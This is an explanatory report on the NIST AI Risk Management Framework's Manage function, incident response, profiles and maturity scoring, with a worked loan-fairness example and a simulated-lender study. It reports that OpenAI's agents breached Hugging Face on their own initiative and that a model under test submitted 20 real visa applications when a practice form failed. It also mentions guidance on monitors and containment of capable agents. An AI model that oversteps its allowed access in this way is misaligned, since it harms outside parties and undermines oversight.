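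The rest of Manage 2 concerns systems in use. The organization maintains them so that they stay valuable (2.2), follows its procedure for previously unknown risks (2.3) and has the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use (2.4). In the hiring case, that could mean letting recruiters override the ranking, hiding it from them while engineers investigate, or shutting the tool down. Manage 2.4 also requires that people understand who is responsible. The organization may be unable to shut the tool down when it needs to if the only person authorized to do so is away, or if no one can process applications without it. A drill in which staff work for a day with the system off would expose both problems.

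### Vendors and incidents

Manage 3 extends the same practices to third-party resources. The organization regularly monitors these resources and applies controls to them (3.1), and includes any pre-trained models used for development in its routine monitoring (3.2). Vendors often build their products on another company's model, and a deployer might not hear about a change to that model unless its contract requires notice. Rao and colleagues list a lack of information sharing about data, model components and incidents among the obstacles to all kinds of monitoring.

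Manage 4 covers plans for running the system and handling problems. An organization implements its monitoring plan, including appeals, incident response and decommissioning (4.1), builds measurable improvements into updates (4.2), and communicates incidents and errors to the relevant AI actors and affected communities (4.3). One example of the resulting document is the City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies based partly on the AI RMF. Its five phases are preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and post-incident activity.

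The template is also based on SP 800-61, NIST's guide to cybersecurity incidents, which fits AI incidents imperfectly. An agency can eradicate malicious software, but it is less clear what it would eradicate from a benefits model that underpays large families. In slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, McGregor distinguishes accidents, security incidents and deliberate misuse, and only some of these involve an attacker. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, adds that an AI system can be the target of an incident or an attacker's tool, for example to make phishing more convincing.

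NIST's report on the workshop, IR 8621, came out in November 2026 and collects participants' views on gaps in preparedness and response. NIST draws a list of future work from it, including updating SP 800-61 and exploring new resources to help model developers prepare. The list also covers monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents and the unclear division of responsibilities. Evidence is particularly hard to collect with AI because running the same input again may not reproduce the failure, so an organization that didn't log the original output may have nothing to examine. Hengesbaugh (2026), a lawyer, observes in *Thought for the week* that few organizations have updated their response plans for AI.

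It is uncertain how much the planned guidance will help an ordinary deployer. NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe two workstreams, one on attacks against AI systems and the other on misuse and malfunction, with an emphasis on national security and public safety. An unfair hiring tool is a malfunction, but it is unlikely to be a national security or public safety concern.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing, a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. Neither necessarily reaches the people harmed, whom Manage 4.3 explicitly includes among those to be informed. Reporting also has gaps. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting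 Regimes*, California officials said that the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

Incidents can also happen before a system is in use. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that Anthropic was testing by having it fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The White House's AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately. An organization that planned only for Manage 4.1, which starts after deployment, would have had no procedure for an incident during testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response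 in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, gives more specific advice. Its ten voluntary practices include checking that monitors work, shutting down unwanted activity, and strengthening containment before an agent resumes. They are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so most buyers of a scoring tool would need only the general idea.

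### A worked example: the loan-scoring model

In an invented example, a lender buys a model that scores loan applications and approves those above a cutoff. The lender worries that the model will approve applicants in group B less often than those in group A, so it decides that group B's approval rate must be at least 0.80 times group A's.

| Step | Subcategory |
|---|---|
| The lender lists the model in its inventory and names the head of consumer lending as its owner | Govern 1.6, 2.1 |
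| It documents the model's purpose and the risk of unequal approvals, and sets the 0.80 tolerance | Map 1.1, 5.1, 1.5 |
| It chooses the ratio of approval rates as its metric, and has analysts outside the lending team run the test | Measure 1.1, 1.3 |
| On 1,000 applicants from each group, the model approves 600 from A and 450 from B, a ratio of 0.75 | Measure 2.1, 2.3, 2.11 |
| The lender decides not to deploy the model and asks the vendor to reduce the gap | Manage 1.1, 1.3 |
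| The vendor retrains the model without one input; a fresh test of the same size approves 600 and 520, a ratio of 0.87 | Measure 2.11 |
| The lender checks that the new model still predicts repayment well enough, then approves deployment | Measure 2.5, Manage 1.1 |
| It records the remaining gap of 80 approvals per 1,000 applicants | Manage 1.4 |
| It arranges to return to manual decisions if the ratio falls below 0.80, retests after each vendor update, and tells affected applicants about errors | Manage 2.4, 3.1, 4.3 |

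The lender runs the second test on new applicants because the vendor might have adjusted the model to suit the old ones. The evidence for the improvement is the result of that test, not the removal of an input, because other inputs may carry the same information.

Each result is an estimate from a sample. A common way to calculate a 95% interval for a ratio of two approval rates is:

interval = ratio × exp(±1.96 × √((1 − a)/A + (1 − b)/B))

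Here *a* and *b* are the two approval rates, and *A* and *B* are the numbers of approvals. In the first test the square root is √(0.40/600 + 0.55/450), or about 0.043, which gives an interval of about 0.69 to 0.82. The second test gives about 0.80 to 0.94.

Every step has a subcategory, but the result depends on choices that NIST leaves to the lender, including the metric. If the metric is a ratio of approval rates, the lender could pass without approving any more applicants from group B. Cutting group A's approvals from 600 to 560 would raise the original model's ratio to just over 0.80. The lender might prefer to compare approval rates among applicants who would have repaid, but it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. This limitation belongs in its Measure 1.1 record of what it cannot measure.

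The lender also chooses the threshold. The retrained model passes at 0.80 but would fail at 0.90, because group B would need 540 approvals and has 520. Neither threshold comes from the AI RMF, and meeting the lender's own tolerance doesn't show that the model complies with lending law, which the lender has to check under Govern 1.1.

The lender also has to decide how to treat uncertainty. If only the estimate must reach 0.80, the first model fails and the retrained one passes comfortably. If the whole interval must lie at or above 0.80, the retrained model still passes, but barely, since 519 approvals from group B instead of 520 would lower the bottom of the interval to 0.7999. A lenient lender might reject a model only if its whole interval lies below 0.80. Even the first model would then pass, because its interval reaches 0.82.

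Requiring the whole interval to pass protects applicants better, but it makes the outcome depend on the size of the test. With 250 applicants per group and the same approval rates, the retrained model's interval would run from about 0.74 to 1.01, and the model would fail. The lender could then pay for a larger test. It shouldn't choose the rule after seeing the results, but none of the 72 subcategories expressly prevents that.

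## How do organizations apply the functions, and does it reduce risk?

NIST and outside researchers have published several tools for applying the Core, including the Playbook, profiles for particular kinds of AI, and a scoring system. There is much less evidence on whether using these tools makes the people affected by AI safer.

### What a Playbook entry contains

The Playbook's suggestions follow the Core subcategory by subcategory. A typical entry has four parts, as in this one for Manage 1.4, on residual risk, from NIST's *Manage*:

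| Part | Content for Manage 1.4 |
|---|---|
| About | An organization may accept or transfer some risks, and these can affect those who buy or use the system |
| Suggested actions | Record residual risks in the response plan, noting which ones the organization accepted, transferred or barely mitigated; set up procedures for disclosing them to downstream AI actors; tell those actors about safe operation, known limitations and suggested warning labels |
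| Transparency and documentation | Four questions, such as who will maintain the system after deployment, and links to three resources |
| References | Seven works, including a handbook for bank examiners and a Microsoft template for impact assessments |

The actions go further than the subcategory because they include disclosure. A vendor that followed them would tell an employer how often its hiring tool wrongly rejects people and which applicants it handles badly. Like the subcategory, the actions don't clearly cover the applicants. The four questions are weaker than the actions because an organization could answer all of them without finding out how large the remaining risk is or who bears it.

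NIST kept the Playbook's suggestions fairly general on purpose. In its *Playbook FAQ*, NIST calls them "specific but not too granular" and says it repeats material so readers can use one category without looking up the others. For example, the four entries under Manage 1 have identical reference lists, with nothing later than 2022. NIST planned to update the Playbook about twice a year but now says the next update will follow the revision of the AI RMF. Readers who want current testing techniques will therefore need other sources as well.

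### Profiles

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), or the Generative AI Profile for short, adapts the Core to systems that produce text, images and other content. It came out in July 2024 and lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST offers one possible way to group them:

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malfunction | Confabulation (confident but false output); dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias or homogenization; third-party components that are hard to trace or vet |
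| Misuse by people | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; obscene or abusive content; threats to information integrity; threats to information security; poor human-AI configuration, such as over-reliance |
| Effects on society | Environmental impacts; intellectual property |
| All three groups | Data privacy |

The profile suggests more than 200 actions for these risks, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026). Each action has a code that links it to a subcategory. For example, GV-1.3-007, the seventh action under Govern 1.3, is to devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. This action makes NIST's stopping rule part of an organization's ordinary work.

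If the employer added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, confabulation would be an obvious risk, since the chatbot might state a license requirement that doesn't exist and deter qualified people. Under GV-1.6-003, the employer would consider recording the underlying model and its version, known issues, and the people responsible for oversight in its inventory. It could skip many of the other actions, because NIST notes that some are relevant only to developers.

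In the profile, NIST suggests actions for only some of the subcategories. Its working group concentrated on governance, the origin of digital content, testing before deployment and incident disclosure, and NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. Some of those risks are no longer speculative. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's computers on their own initiative, and none of the profile's 12 risk definitions clearly covers that kind of attack.

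A developer facing 72 subcategories and 200 actions also needs to know where to start. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, give an answer for companies that build large models with many uses. Their profile, from the University of California, Berkeley, names nine high-priority steps as the minimum they expect. The steps draw on 11 subcategories:

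| Function | High-priority subcategories | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 2.1, 4.2 | Takes on the risk work it is best placed to do; reports risk factors to others |
| Map | 1.1, 1.5, 5.1 | Identifies foreseeable uses and misuses; sets risk thresholds; looks for potentially severe or catastrophic impacts |
| Measure | 1.1, 3.2 | Has testers attack the model; tracks important risks even if it can't measure them |
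| Manage | 1.1, 1.3, 2.3, 2.4 | Revisits all these steps at each major go/no-go decision; applies controls such as staged release |

Barrett and colleagues read Govern 2.1 in a way that addresses a problem the Core leaves open, which is who in the supply chain should handle a risk. They give that responsibility to a developer that has substantially more information about the risk, or ability to deal with it, than others in the chain. A model's developer could not then rely on an employer to discover dangerous behavior that only the developer can test for. They also cite NIST's stopping rule under Map 1.5 as an example of a threshold that a developer should set.

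The minimum list suits its intended users better than it would suit the employer. It omits all 13 evaluations in Measure 2, although the full profile has guidance on them. An employer that followed only the minimum list could therefore skip Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, which is probably the most important evaluation for a hiring tool.

NIST is planning another profile, for critical infrastructure, which Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note* on April 7, 2026. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk management practices and explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. Infrastructure has some unusual needs, such as predictable behavior, systems that fail safely and compatibility with old equipment. Sheh and Stanley give the example of an optimization system that loses performance gradually under bad conditions and alerts its human supervisors. They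 set out aims and ask for input, including on points of confusion in existing guidance, but don't yet suggest actions tied to subcategories.

### Scoring an organization's practice

An organization can follow any of these tools carefully or carelessly. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a maturity model for telling the difference. A maturity model describes stages in how well an organization does something. The paper's questionnaire has 60 statements in nine topics, which together cover all the subcategories. The statements describe actions that an evaluator can check, such as "We regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to our AI systems." Evaluators can score every statement or only the nine topics, and they leave out statements that don't yet apply to a system's stage of development.

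Each score runs from 1 to 5 and depends on three metrics:

- Coverage: how much of the relevant material in the AI RMF the organization addresses.
- Robustness: whether the work is regular, systematic, adaptive and well resourced, with trained staff and the involvement of all core business units.
- Input diversity: how wide a range of people inside and outside the organization contribute.

Robustness draws on the implementation tiers in NIST's cybersecurity and privacy frameworks, the component that NIST dropped from the AI RMF during drafting.

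The evaluator rates each metric low, medium or high, for 1, 2 or 3 points. A total of 3 points gives a score of 1; 4 or 5 points, a score of 2; 6 or 7, a score of 3; 8, a score of 4; and 9, a score of 5. Suppose the employer tests its hiring tool for bias and security but not privacy (medium coverage). It tests on a fixed schedule with trained staff and a proper budget (high robustness), but consults nobody outside the personnel department (low diversity). Its total is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 points, for a score of 3. Consulting recruiters, applicants and disability groups could raise its diversity rating to high, bringing the total to 8 points and the score to 4.

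The score doesn't depend on the test results, so the employer could score 4 even if its tests showed a strong bias against older applicants. Dotan and colleagues chose to score processes rather than outcomes, as NIST does, partly because fairness depends heavily on context. They acknowledge that a company could use a good score to make harmful practices look respectable. They also expect evaluators to differ widely. In the example, an evaluator who gave a low coverage rating because of the missing privacy tests would arrive at 5 points and a score of 2. The written evidence behind each score is therefore more useful than the number.

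Average scores for each function can be more informative than a single total. High scores for Govern and low scores elsewhere might mean that a company has written policies it doesn't follow. A company that scores well on Govern and Manage but badly on Map and Measure may be acting on risks it doesn't understand.

Dotan and colleagues also wanted the model to suit companies that develop in different orders. They suggest that large companies may start with policy, while small ones may start by mapping, measuring and managing risks and write company-wide policies later. This is plausible but not a measured result. The idea came partly from a startup's worry that it would score badly because it had not written down practices it already followed.

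The suggestion conflicts less than it seems to with NIST's expectation that most users will begin with Govern, because Govern covers leadership and responsibility as well as written policy. Dotan and colleagues cite research that in small firms the motivation for responsible innovation typically comes from the founder. A founder who personally checks every model has started on Govern without writing anything. This arrangement can easily fail when the founder is busy or leaves, so even a small firm would benefit from a page listing who checks what and who can stop a release.

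### How many organizations use it, and what it counts for in law

There is little evidence on how many organizations use the AI RMF. Simons and Broniatowski cite Kolo's 2025 article on mid-sized enterprises as evidence of a gap between knowing about the framework and adopting it. Dhiman writes that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the framework as an expected baseline. This gives suppliers a reason to say they use it, whether or not they apply it thoroughly.

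A broader survey also suggests that organizations adopt AI faster than they govern it. Business Journal Daily reported that in a 2026 survey of 401 US IT leaders at organizations with 200 to 5,000 employees, 82% said their organization had AI in production or widespread use, but only 26% said AI was "scaled and governed enterprise-wide". The survey came from Netrio, which sells IT services to such companies. The 26% figure combines scale and governance, so it might leave out a company that carefully governs a single system. Neither figure measures use of the AI RMF.

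A company's general statement that it manages AI risk deserves some caution. Dotan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 76% of large companies reported AI ethics commitments, dedicated staff or public advocacy in 2022, before the framework's release. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping an incident log. Some companies may have done this work without disclosing it, but the gap is large.

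Following the framework can give a company some legal protection. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, a court cannot hold a company liable for a violation if the company discovers it through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework. Compliance alone is not a defense, and a company that finds the violation through testing gets the same protection without following any framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have given the AI RMF a larger role. The framework helped define a reasonable risk management policy, as LexBlog explains, and could have supported a defense in court. But Colorado replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect. The new version drops the duty of care, impact assessments and risk management programs, according to Lieberman's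 *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026). It will apply from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

### A test with simulated lenders

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, looked directly at what happens between using the framework and reducing risk. They did not observe real lenders. They gave a language model, GPT-5.5, the text of the AI RMF and asked it to respond as someone working at a consumer lender. The prompts varied in three ways:

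- Role: a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager or the owner of the AI system.
- System: a conventional model that scores the risk of a loan, or an assistant built on a large language model that helps underwriters.
- Hard case: a borderline decision against a borrower with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, or staff who had drifted from the intended workflow and relied too much on the system.

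That makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. The researchers generated five answers for each, or 120 in all, and had a language model score them separately.

The scoring distinguished governance activity, such as reviews and dashboards, from governance value, which an answer had only if that activity improved the organization's ability to see, decide or correct something. To judge how well the work could travel through an organization, the scorer rated four components from 0 to 2 and took the lowest:

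score = min(role translation, responsibility mapping, value to other levels, connection to authority)

An answer scored badly if it described excellent local procedures but no way to reach a decision-maker. To show risk reduction, an answer also had to explain specifically how the action would make harm less likely or less severe.

All 120 answers turned the framework into sensible local tasks and identified who was responsible for what. Only 57 achieved full governance value, and the role made an enormous difference. All 30 answers from the top executive succeeded, compared with 18 of 30 from the line executive, six from the middle manager and three from the system owner. Only 22 of the 120 plausibly reduced risk. Each hard case had 20 answers per system:

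| Hard case | Scoring model: governance value | Scoring model: risk reduction | Assistant: governance value | Assistant: risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly justified decision | 8 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Apparent disparity | 13 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| Drift and over-reliance | 6 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 27 | 17 | 30 | 5 |

The two systems did about equally well on governance value, but the scoring model did much better on risk reduction (p = 0.008, Fisher's exact test). Simons and Broniatowski connect this difference to how well the framework fitted each system. The fit was complete in all 60 answers about the scoring model and in 33 of the 60 about the assistant. Nineteen answers about the assistant had governance value without a complete fit, and none plausibly reduced risk.

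The researchers give two reasons. First, the people who notice problems often lack the authority to fix them. A system owner may see that underwriters accept the assistant's suggestions too readily but be unable to pause the assistant or pay for a new workflow. Executives can do both if the warning reaches them in a form they can use. Second, some risks arise from how people use a system. A lender can monitor a scoring model's thresholds, error rates and override records. But an assistant may influence which facts an underwriter notices and how the underwriter justifies a decision, even if its text is accurate. A lender that tests only the model could miss that influence.

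Simons and Broniatowski recommend that NIST's guidance connect each activity to the decision it improves, the person who interprets any warnings, the authority needed to act and the available corrections. For the hiring tool, a monitoring plan could require recruiters to record when they disagree with the ranking, and a named manager to review those records each month. It could also let the system owner hide the ranking for a week while executives decide what to do, so that someone close to the problem can act before the next management meeting.

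The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The large difference between roles is partly a result of the scoring, because an answer needed a connection to authority and executives start with more authority. Risk reduction never appeared without governance value, but this is nearly true by definition, because the researchers treated risk reduction as a further step beyond governance value. They acknowledge that they used simulated people, one industry and an unvalidated scoring method. The simulated staff also knew unusually well who was responsible for what, so real employees might do worse even at the local tasks.

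The experiment also had no comparison group. Every prompt included the AI RMF, so the results, 22 successes and 98 other answers, can't be used to judge whether the framework helped. The same simulated staff might have done equally well with a lender's ordinary risk policy, or with no guidance at all. The researchers propose repeating the test with human participants or real teams in organizations with stronger and weaker governance. To find out whether the framework reduces risk, such a study would also need to include similar teams working without it and count actual harms, such as wrongly refused loans, before and after its introduction.
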